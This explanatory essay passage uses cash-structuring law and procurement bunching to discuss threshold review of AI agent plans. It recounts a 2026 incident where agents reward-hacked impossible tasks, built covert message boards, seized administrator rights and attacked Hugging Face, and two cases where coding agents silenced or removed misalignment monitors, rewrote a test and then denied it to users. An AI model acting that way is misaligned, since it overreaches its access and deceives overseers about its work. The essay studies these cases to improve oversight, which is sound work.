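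The test would need far more ordinary projects than the benchmarks contain. In CSTM-Bench, the full-log reader raised no false alarms on 14 scenarios of ordinary work, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 19%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 ordinary projects without a false alarm.

If reviewers with the inventory stopped many more sequences than those with only the current plan, that would be strong evidence for combined review. If the full log helped much less than the inventory, the company should work on keeping an accurate inventory instead of giving reviewers more to read.

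## What happens when people adapt to a threshold: cash reporting and public contracts

A six-month experiment would reveal little about how people behave after living with a limit for years. American banks have reported large cash transactions for more than half a century, and many of their customers know exactly where the limit is. Over that time, the US government has tried a fixed limit, a rule for adding up small amounts, a ban on deliberate splitting and a search for suspicious patterns, which are much the same options a plan reviewer has.

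### A limit that resets every business day

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals were increasingly using banks to move money. The Act lets the Treasury require reports of cash transactions. The Treasury set the reporting threshold at $10,000 in 1972, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The bank, not the customer, files the report. The report only adds the transaction to records that investigators can search; it doesn't stop the transaction or accuse anyone of a crime.

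Banks must total the cash a person deposits in one business day and, separately, the cash they withdraw. Two deposits of $6,000 on a Monday therefore trigger a report, but the count starts again on Tuesday. A shop that deposits $9,500 in cash on two days each week can deposit $988,000 a year without triggering a report, even if its owner has never heard of the limit.

A cumulative budget that never resets, of the kind proposed for AI agents, would work badly for cash reporting. If banks never restarted the count, a shop depositing $2,000 a week would pass $10,000 in the sixth week. Nearly every business that takes cash would soon be in the records, so finding one there would not help investigators. A total that never resets suits resources that a project should eventually stop using. For legitimate activity that continues indefinitely, a reviewer has to choose a period over which to count,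 and people can adapt to the period as well as to the amount.

At first, no law specifically banned splitting a transaction to stay below the reporting threshold. Prosecutors relied on general laws against concealing facts from the government, and the courts disagreed about whether these applied to customers, who had no duty to report anything. In 1986, Congress made this practice, known as structuring, an offence. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to anyone who does it "for the purpose of evading" a report. A Senate committee explained that a person who turned $18,000 in cash into two $9,000 cheques at different banks could be liable if they did it so that neither bank would have to report it, but not if they did it for any other reason.

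Unlike the daily count, the offence has no time window. It can involve several days and several banks, even if no bank handled more than $10,000 on any one day. But prosecutors now had to prove why a customer had split the money, much as a court applying the end-result test in tax law has to find out what the parties intended.

### A blackjack debt

In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in Reno, Nevada, and the casino gave him a week to pay. He returned with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him the casino had to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. The banks told him they had to report large cash transactions too, so he bought cheques for $9,500 each and used them to pay $76,000 of the debt.

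A jury found that Ratzlaf knew about the banks' reporting duty and had split the money to avoid triggering it. The trial judge had told the jurors that they didn't have to decide whether he knew that splitting it was illegal. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction 5–4. The penalty applied only to people who "willfully" broke the law, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that this word would add nothing if intending to avoid the report were enough. The government also had to prove that Ratzlaf knew that splitting the money was illegal.

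Ginsburg argued that people who aren't criminals also split transactions. A business owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that the bank's reports would attract burglars, or want to keep a former spouse from learning about the money. Many Americans also legally split gifts, giving $10,000 on 31 December and the same amount the next day to stay within an annual tax limit.

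Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, answered that tax law accepts this sort of avoidance as part of the system, but avoiding a cash report deprives the government of the information the rule exists to collect. In his view, an owner with real business reasons for two deposits a week would not be structuring, because the offence already required the purpose of evading a report. Ignorance of the law is normally no defence, and Blackmun feared that the new requirement would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. Ginsburg replied that juries could infer a defendant's knowledge from his conduct, as they already did in similar cases.

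Congress sided with Blackmun later that year. The text in FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* shows that the offence now has its own penalty clause, without the word "willfully". The maximum is five years in prison, or ten if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that a customer knew structuring was illegal, but must still prove that the customer knew about the banks' duty to report and meant to prevent a report.

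The mail-order company could similarly forbid its planners to split a plan to avoid review. Reviewers would then need evidence from outside the plans, such as the conversation at the casino in Ratzlaf's case, because two small plans could also be the natural way to do the work.

People also need to hear about such a rule. In 1988, the Treasury proposed that banks tell their cash customers about the structuring offence, but withdrew the proposal a year later. A customer could therefore learn about the $10,000 limit from a teller without learning that it was a crime to stay below it on purpose. A company that announces a limit to its teams can easily mention the ban on splitting at the same time.

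### What the pattern revealed

Banks themselves also look for structuring. A bank must file a suspicious-activity report if transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade a cash report. This is a form of combined review, since the bank can consider several weeks of deposits together.

Teams of federal, state and local investigators searched bank reports for cases to pursue. If a pattern of transactions suggested structuring, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, could obtain a warrant and seize the money. The government could then keep the money through civil forfeiture, which does not require a criminal conviction. The government only had to show that structuring had more likely than not occurred.

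The results appear in TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. The auditors took a random sample of investigations from the fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which structuring was the main ground for a civil seizure. They could determine where the money came from in 278 of them:

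| What the auditors found | Investigations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Money from an illegal source, or used in another illegal activity | 26 | 9% |
| Lawful money, with a tax violation | 21 | 8% |
| Lawful money, with no sign of any offence except the alleged structuring | 231 | 83% |

The government kept $17.1 million from the 231 owners in the last row, an average of about $74,000 each. Most of the owners with lawful money ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

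The pattern was a much better sign of structuring than of other crimes. The auditors read records of 229 interviews with owners. In 141 of them (62%), the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted deliberately keeping amounts below $10,000. Many of these owners had probably committed the offence as Congress had defined it. But cash reports are meant to help investigators find other crimes, and in five cases out of six the auditors found no evidence of any. The sample covers only accounts that investigators had chosen to seize, so it doesn't show how common crime is among all customers who deposit amounts near the limit.

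In 54 of the 229 cases, the owner offered a reasonable explanation. Some owners had insurance policies that limited how much cash they could handle, the sort of innocent reason Ginsburg had in mind. In 43 of the 54 cases, the auditors found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanation.

Some of the records also contained signs of innocence. The auditors examined documents supporting the seizures in 235 investigations. In 68, the documents listed some transactions above $10,000, which is odd for someone trying to avoid reports. In 87, the customer had made several smaller transactions on the same day that together exceeded the limit. The rule for adding up same-day transactions worked as intended in those cases, and the bank filed a report, usually without the customer knowing.

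Investigators held 210 of the 229 interviews after the seizure, so the judges who approved the warrants had not heard the owners' explanations. The IRS said it often acted first to stop owners from moving the money. Of the 252 owners with lawful money, only one pursued her case until a judge decided it, and she won because the government had missed a deadline. The courts therefore hardly ever examined whether the pattern of deposits proved an intent to avoid reporting.

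Agencies that helped with a case could also ask for a share of the money. Of the $57.5 million forfeited in structuring cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2015, the Treasury had approved $25.3 million for other agencies by September 2015. The prospect of a share gave those agencies a reason to prefer quick seizures, though these figures don't prove that money influenced the choice of cases.

In October 2014, the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawful money for structuring alone, unless exceptional circumstances justified the seizure and a senior official approved it. The number of investigations with such civil seizures was already declining, and it fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the next year. The IRS later sent about 1,861 letters telling owners how to ask for their money back, and it had received 454 petitions when the audit appeared. It still objected to the auditors' distinction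 between lawful and unlawful money, because the structuring law doesn't make one.

Congress turned much of the new policy into law with the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner split it to conceal another crime. Owners can also ask for a prompt court hearing. The Act leaves the offence unchanged, so prosecutors can still charge someone who structures lawful money.

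The IRS feared that the money would disappear if it asked first. A plan reviewer rarely has that worry, because a request for a cloud account can normally wait until the team explains why it made three similar requests, each just below the limit.

### The limit today

Inflation has made the unchanged $10,000 limit stricter. If the Treasury had adjusted it for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, according to GAO. The number of cash reports has risen by about 62% since fiscal year 2002, probably in part because of inflation. With an adjusted limit, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports every year since 2014. The total since 2001 is more than 322 million, according to a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress.

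Law enforcement agencies used only a small portion of the cash reports during the period GAO reviewed. Even so, the main subject appeared in cash reports in nearly 67% of IRS investigators' cases in fiscal year 2025, and in suspicious-activity reports in nearly 80%, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*.

Both can be true because they measure different things. Suppose banks file 10 million reports and investigators look into 3,000 people, 2,000 of whom appear in one report each. Two thirds of the investigations then involve a report, but only 0.02% of the reports concern anyone under investigation. Even when an investigation involves a report, the report may not have started the case or helped to solve it. But the reports may discourage some criminals from using banks, and a count of reports used would miss that benefit.

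In October 2025, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN, and four other regulators tried to reduce needless reports about possible structuring. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that a transaction at or near $10,000 doesn't require a suspicious-activity report unless the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect an attempt to evade reporting. The guidance clarifies the existing rules without changing them. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, a Treasury under-secretary considered it inefficient to spend so much time and money reporting data about legitimate businesses.

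The guidance also confirms that banks don't have to document a decision not to file. This saves work, but the next employee who notices the same customer may have to start the review again. In a pipeline, where weak signs may appear months apart, a one-line note about why a reviewer dismissed the first sign would be worth keeping.

The $10,000 limit may soon rise. In July 2026, members of both parties urged FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to raise it (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). She said senior Treasury officials might raise it, although a related rule proposal did not include the change. *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* (Hill, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel in September that the administration was moving towards looser reporting requirements. A higher limit would spare many ordinary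 businesses from reporting, but it would also let people who want to avoid reports handle more cash at a time without triggering one.

The Treasury may also consider how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A long, harmless history is evidence that a customer is honest. In an AI pipeline, the same policy would relax review as accounts, data and permissions accumulate. A reviewer who trusts a planner more over time should therefore still check what it has left behind.

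Along part of the border with Mexico, the limit has moved the other way. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes an order that requires businesses such as money transmitters and currency exchangers in certain parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions starting at $1,000. FinCEN also encourages them to report transactions that appear structured to stay below $1,000, so it evidently expects people to adapt to the new limit. Each order can last at most 180 days, but FinCEN has issued and renewed them since early 2025, and the current one runs until 1 March 2027.

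### Contracts just below the limit

Cash reports are a poor way to measure how many people adapt, because people who successfully avoid a report leave nothing to count. Public contracts are easier to study when researchers can see contract values on both sides of a limit. Public bodies often have to hold an open competition for contracts above a certain value, but have more freedom to choose who may bid on smaller ones.

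A Czech reform created new limits of this kind, below which public bodies could select potential contractors in advance. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2017) looked for contracts bunching just below these limits. If officials ignored a limit, the number of contracts would normally change smoothly across it. But contracts may also cluster at certain values for unrelated reasons, such as a preference for round numbers. Palguta and Pertold therefore compared the pattern before and after the reform, as they explain in an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*.

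The following invented figures show how the comparison works for a new limit of 10 million:

| Value of contract | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 million | 100 | 150 |
| 10 to 11 million | 90 | 40 |

If nothing else changed, the reform shifted about 50 contracts below the limit, a third of the 150 in the lower band. The other 100 would have been there anyway, and the method doesn't show which contracts were shifted.

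Contracts for construction works and services bunched just below the new limits, and contracts for goods did so less. That difference would make sense if officials can adjust the size of a building job more easily than the price of a standard product. Palguta and Pertold found that the probability of a manipulated contract going to a firm that could hide its owners had tripled. This makes it less likely that officials only wanted to avoid paperwork, though hidden ownership doesn't prove corruption.

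Bunching doesn't show how officials got below a limit. Palguta, in *Nonlinear Incentive Schemes and Corruption in Public Procurement*, had already found sharp breaks at older Czech limits in contracts from 2005 to 2010. He studied the contract values that officials expected before the award. An official could lower that figure by splitting a purchase, making an optimistic estimate or reducing the purchase's scope, which might even save public money.

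People also differ in how much they adapt to the same kind of limit. In *Procurement with Manipulation*, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found substantial bunching in Italian public works, but only in administrations led by appointed rather than elected officials. This manipulation of contract values increased the use of procedures that left officials more discretion. Coviello and colleagues also point out that limits on discretion can hinder good administration as well as misuse, so some officials may have had good reasons for avoiding them.

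Adaptation can also mislead attempts to test whether a limit works. Researchers often compare cases just above a limit with cases just below it, assuming that the two groups are otherwise alike. Palguta and Pertold warn that this assumption fails when officials choose which side a contract falls on. The mail-order company would have the same problem if it compared plans just above and just below its review limit. If teams with something to hide kept their plans small, the plans above the limit would look safer, and the company might credit its reviewers for a difference that came from the teams' choices.

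Procurement law often bans splitting too. The European Union's 2014 directive on public procurement forbids authorities to divide a purchase if that keeps it outside the rules, unless they have objective reasons. For regular purchases, it also requires them to add up similar contracts over a period such as 12 months. An authority can break the ban even if nobody can prove why it divided the purchase, because it has to supply the reasons itself, whereas in a US structuring case the government has to prove the customer's purpose.

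A rule based on effect also suits a company's internal reviews. If plans that cost more than 500 need a full review, three plans of 400 for the same supplier in one month would count as a single plan of 1,200 and need one too. The team could then explain that the plans are unrelated, and nobody would have to accuse it of anything.

The company can also look for bunching in its own records. If many more plans cost between 450 and 500 after it introduces the limit, and fewer cost slightly more than 500, its planners have probably adapted. As with the Czech contracts, bunching doesn't show which plans changed, so it is a better reason to lengthen the period or vary the limit than to punish a particular team. Bunching can also occur without any attempt to avoid review. If plans below 500 win approval more often, and developers train the next planner on approved plans, that planner will tend to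 propose plans that cost just under 500.

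## Does the build-up need a planner who intends it?

A planner that learned from approved plans could keep its costs just under 500 without aiming to avoid review, whereas customers who split their deposits to prevent a report did have that aim. If a dangerous build-up requires intent, a company should search its pipeline for a scheming planner. If it doesn't, the search may find no such planner while the danger grows, and the company would do better to check what has accumulated.

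### Different goals, same first step

Several AI researchers, including Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, have argued that a highly capable agent would tend to gather resources and power because these help with almost any final goal. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell replied that this projects human drives onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics.

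They model the world as a Markov decision process, which has a limited number of states and actions, and in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. An optimal agent chooses whatever actions earn the highest total, with later rewards discounted by γ as in ordinary RL. The power of a state s is how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many goals:

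power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [best possible total from s − reward in s itself]

The subtraction removes the reward for being in s, and the factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average reward there. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, and with three states it is 3/4.

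Suppose that a planner without a cloud account can reach only one final state, while a planner with an account can reach three others. If the four final states have four different rewards, there are 24 ways to assign them. In 18 of these, the highest reward is in a state that requires an account. A planner that maximizes only the reward of its final state would therefore open the account in 75% of the assignments, even though none of them rewards having an account in itself.

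The paper's proof relies on a similar symmetry. If one set of options contains a copy of another, swapping the rewards of matching states turns any goal that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger set. Goals that favour the larger set are therefore at least as common. Shutdown is an important case because an agent that is switched off has only one state left.

The result holds only if the agent cares about later rewards. At γ = 0 it looks only one step ahead, and with independent rewards from the same distribution it has no general preference for the side with more options later. (MONA removes the incentive for multi-step tricks in training in much the same way.) The main results also concern optimal agents, and Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to extend them to the imperfect behaviour that real systems learn.

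A more serious objection is that developers don't pick goals at random, so we can't learn which goal a trained planner will have by counting possible goals. Most goals may be better served by staying switched on, but for a goal that rewards only being switched off, shutdown is the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of power depends on which goals go into the average.

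Seeking power can also be the wrong step for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is best for only a third of goals and the second for two thirds. This can happen because power measures how well an agent can do on average, not how often an action is best. An action that is far better for a few goals can have the higher average even if another action is slightly better for most goals.

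The theory gives a plan reviewer another reason to treat a request for general resources as weak evidence of any particular aim. If 90% of staged projects and 75% of ordinary ones need an outside account, a request for one multiplies the odds of staging by only 0.9/0.75 = 1.2. At that rate, the reviewer in the earlier example needed 38 independent steps to reach even odds. She can infer little about what a planner wants from a large stock of accounts and credentials, but she can use it to judge what the planner could do.

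### How success can reinforce a habit

The optimal agents in this theory consider their future. A trained planner can acquire the same habits without considering its future if developers select planners for their final success, as when the mail-order company keeps the planner with the fewest complaints.

Suppose a planner leaves a standing account behind in 20% of its projects. Those projects succeed 60% of the time, and the others 50%. If developers train the next planner to imitate the successful projects, it will leave an account behind in 23% of its projects, since 0.12/(0.12 + 0.40) = 0.23. After ten such rounds, the share is about 61%. No component has to represent the account as a means to an end for this to happen, and the developers may never notice that the account matters.

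OpenAI found signs of this process when it investigated a July 2026 incident in which its AI agents, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report traces some of the agents' behaviour to the training of the model mainly responsible, an internal research model never intended for release.

In one training task, an agent had to set a post's update time to a particular value on a simulated social media site, but the site had no control for doing so. The agent explored its surroundings, found that it had far more access than the task required, used that access to change the time, and then received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

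Agents in training also sometimes left notes in shared systems, often as a memory aid or to test how a system worked. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they weren't the only agents there, and began using the shared systems to cooperate. OpenAI reports that training then reinforced this behaviour. During one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

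These increases are consistent with rewards causing them, but they could have other causes, such as growing skill. A comparison run without the rewards would be a better test.

### From a stray file to a break-in

OpenAI meant to isolate its agents from one another, but many of them could reach the same internal store of software packages, which let them install programs without direct internet access. Much of the state that carried over during the incident built up in that store.

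OpenAI's technical report on the incident appeared in August, as did METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote the latter with a researcher from Redwood Research. The last column below shows whether the agents appear to have had a later use in mind.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What it left behind | Later use in view? |
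|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tried and failed to reach the internet for a task that couldn't be done without it | A file in the store | No, the file was a by-product |
| 12–13 May | An agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and other agents found and added notes | An improvised message board | Yes, help with their own tasks |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet, partly with information from the board | Knowledge of how to do it again | Yes, for the tasks at hand |
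| 26 June | Agents in a hacking test gained administrator rights over the store | Lasting administrator accounts | Probably continued access, for no stated final purpose |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders traced the activity to the test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop | The accounts and the board | Not applicable |
| 5–7 July | Responders discovered the takeover, and OpenAI replaced the store and resumed testing | An empty store, but models trained while the old board existed | Not applicable |
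| 8–10 July | Agents built a new board and shared notes and Hugging Face credentials they had found in public | Tools, notes and credentials | Yes, openly for other agents |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face | Among other things, key material in the store | Unclear for the key material |
| 19 July | Agents running a different model found that material and regained administrator rights | A new administrator account, which responders deleted | Unclear |

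The file from 8 May is the clearest example of something nobody planned, but its importance is uncertain. OpenAI doesn't claim that it inspired the note four days later, and the agent that wrote the note seems to have had the idea independently. OpenAI's list of key events also includes the first file that agents wrote to the store, on 20 April, but doesn't give its purpose. Either file may be an early sign of what agents could do there rather than a cause of what followed.

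The agent that wrote the note of 12 May wanted only a protein database that its task required. At first the agents did not need to hack anything to use the message board, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the store. A reviewer checking the note's purpose would have found a request for a file and nothing about Hugging Face.

By 27 June, responders knew that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the network, but the test continued. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or the significance of the agents' communication when the company dealt with the takeover in early July. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

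Replacing the store removed the messages and the administrator accounts, but two days later agents built a new board in a different way. OpenAI had trained these agents while the old board existed, so part of what carried over may have been a habit in the model, which an inventory of files, accounts and permissions would not have included. METR's account also fits another explanation, that any capable agent in the same situation might have had the same idea. The agent that founded the main board was looking for ways to cheat when it discovered that it could create folders in the store, and it thought of using folder names as messages only hours later. It didn't know that other agents had already started another board that day.

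The agents that regained administrator rights on 19 July ran a model with different later training from that of the agents that had left the key material. Because the material was already there, they needed no agreement with the earlier agents, just as a MONA agent needs none to exploit a camera that is already blocked.

The shared place doesn't have to belong to the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The number of posts doesn't show whether the agents expected anyone to use them later, but a company that checks only its own systems would miss the posts.

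### What the agents wanted

In the test, each agent had to break into a program through a named weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the named weakness didn't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so a task from that group was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

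The agents soon worked out how to reconstruct the flags without breaking into the programs. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mostly because they hoped to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's set-up didn't include this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the reconstructed flags. An observer who knew the real rules would have struggled to guess their aim, since the attack didn't improve their scores.

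METR used AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever opportunities appeared | 44 |
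| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR's staff didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. They found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. Two thirds of the agents wanted infrastructure or credentials in general, as the theory of power-seeking would suggest. But these were trained models in a setting that rewarded hacking, so the figure doesn't test the theorem.

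Some agents prepared for a future in which they would have no part. The founder of the main board passed its notes to an agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which later directed hundreds of others. Other agents set up scripts to report on the scoring after the agents had stopped. They expected no benefit from this, and a fault in the script could have made them fail.

These agents left messages for one another, which let them work around the lack of memory that Drexler counted on. They also came up with the same ideas independently. When the board became too crowded to read, one agent created a mailbox for replies, and about five hours later another agent created one too, apparently without having seen the first.

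By the time of the attack, many agents knew they were exceeding their task. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised malicious activity and refused to take part. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. The final steps were therefore deliberate, at least in the sense that agents knew what they were doing and knew that nobody had authorised it.

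The attack seems to have become an aim only in the last few days. METR traces the search for Hugging Face credentials to 9 July, when the board's founder became interested in one restricted dataset. The agent that coordinated much of the other work did not make that search a priority. Neither account contains evidence that anyone was working towards a break-in at Hugging Face when the first notes appeared in May.

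OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to reward hacking by very persistent models that had impossible tasks, and calls the agents' actions a by-product of trying to solve the test. A separate OpenAI summary also describes them as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The high share of unsolved tasks on the board supports this explanation, as does a later experiment in which giving the models the instructions and software that customers get could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But an agent that wanted to avoid detection might also behave better in a setting that looked more like normal use.

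The agents that gave up their own chances are harder to explain as individual reward hackers. Some believed that the scorer would reject them anyway, so they had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate when cooperation helped, and the models may have carried that habit over to this setting. Neither explanation requires a lasting shared goal, but a habit of helping other agents can support a build-up almost as well as a common plan could.

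METR's evidence covers the later part of this history much better than the beginning. Its team spent only six days at OpenAI, so it investigated only events between 26 June and 13 July. The team saw just one transcript from before OpenAI replaced the store. The investigation excluded the training runs in May and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the team couldn't question the research model.

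The team received about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. The team noticed no lies in the model's analysis but couldn't rule them out. The evidence that the attacking agents acted deliberately in July therefore has some independent support, but the account of how the build-up began in May comes only from OpenAI.

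### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases that involved far fewer agents but in which intent is harder to judge. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes how agents doing routine programming inside the company weakened the systems that monitor for misbehaviour.

In the first case, a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to create test tasks from staff feedback on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent was not to post anything there while searching. When the misalignment monitor stalled, the agent first concluded that this rule didn't apply to automatic safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then changed its mind and ordered the alerts suppressed, so the second emptied their recipient lists. The monitor kept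 recording its findings but no longer alerted anyone. The first agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

In the second case, a user asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a system from an existing example without changing the user's tools. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When the Astra agent passed the work to a subordinate agent, it softened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the example, and both agents took that as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. When the user asked the Astra agent whether it had removed the monitor, it said it hadn't.

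The agent may simply be following its instructions too literally. "Post nothing" can be read to include alerts, and an exact copy of an example that lacks a monitor will also lack one. An agent that doesn't understand why monitoring matters may treat it like any other component that conflicts with its instructions.

The other reading is that the models tend to avoid monitoring in particular and look for instructions that seem to allow them to do so. The first agent had found the sensible interpretation before abandoning it, and the Astra agent had weakened an explicit prohibition. The Astra agent's false answer is the strongest evidence for this reading, but it came after the decision whose motive is in question, and it could reflect a general tendency to report finished work inaccurately.

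Before Astra's release, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal programming tasks in a simulation, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't settle the question, because Astra may be better behaved overall and still have a particular weakness involving monitoring. OpenAI also cautions that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

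Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet and plans three kinds of test. The first uses pairs of evaluations. A pair could, for example, differ only in whether the component that blocks the work is a safety monitor or an ordinary activity log. If agents removed both equally often, they would probably be careless about obstacles in general. If they removed the log in 1% of runs and the monitor in 5%, that would suggest they were avoiding monitoring. OpenAI would need about 280 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the 5% significance level.

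The company also plans to restart agents from the same point many times to see how they continue. If the agent silenced the alerts in only one run in 100, the original decision was unusual, whereas 60 in 100 would suggest a stable tendency. Changing the instructions slightly before each restart could then show which words affect the decision. The third test examines the models' internal activations, the numbers they compute while working. These might show whether a model, when it decides, treats the monitor as something to evade, even if it never writes that.

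These changes could outlast the tasks that produced them. OpenAI has seen several cases in which an agent that was still being monitored launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. A later plan could use such a deployment without review, whether or not the agent that launched it had wanted that.

OpenAI can close this gap without waiting for the tests. It has updated the automatic reviewer of its programming agents to block attempts to disable monitoring, and it plans to shut down any workload that lacks an adequate safety case. The tests matter more for deciding what to do about the models. Clearer instructions and better training on the purpose of monitoring may be enough if the models are too literal. But if they avoid monitoring in particular, a clearer instruction might only lead them to avoid it on different grounds.

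## Judging earlier approvals once the outcome is known

Nobody would have looked for the files that OpenAI's agents left in a software store in April and May if the agents had never reached Hugging Face. Investigators start from the harm and work backwards, so they collect the early steps that led towards it and pass over the many that led nowhere. Sceptics can make a strong case that the appearance of a plan proves very little, because once a sequence has ended badly, its early steps look like preparation whether or not they were. The reviewer who approved those steps also seems careless, although she may have judged them as well as anyone could.

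Psychological research on two biases supports the sceptics. Hindsight bias leads people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Outcome bias leads them to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew. According to *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, both biases make people judge earlier conduct more harshly after an accident, although the legal test is only whether the conduct was reasonable at the time.

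### How an ending changes the beginning

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiment on hindsight bias in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted it as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave students short descriptions of real events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, each with four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups were each also told that one of the outcomes had really happened, which was false for three of the groups. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

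Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 34%, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. The corresponding figures for a Gurkha victory were 21% and 38%. In all 24 such comparisons across the events, students rated the reported outcome as more likely when they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. One sentence in the description said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. In the same way, an outside account at the mail-order company that looked like a minor detail in cycle 1 could seem more important after a theft.

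Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In a second experiment, students were asked to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, but they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told it. In a third, students guessed how others who didn't know the outcome had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. An investigator who asks what a reviewer should have seen faces much the same task as the students in the third experiment.

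These numbers only partly support the sceptics. A rise of 11 points can't make an unlikely plot seem nearly certain, and only 2% of the students who knew an outcome called it inevitable. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the original experiment, two of which failed, including one from 2025. The successful one, with 890 participants, repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore what they know. Other researchers have found hindsight bias in surgeons, voters and nurses, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on Fischhoff's students alone.

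### Good decisions with bad results

Someone can estimate every risk correctly and still judge a decision by how it turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) isolated this bias by telling participants the exact risks. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Participants rated the quality of the physician's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

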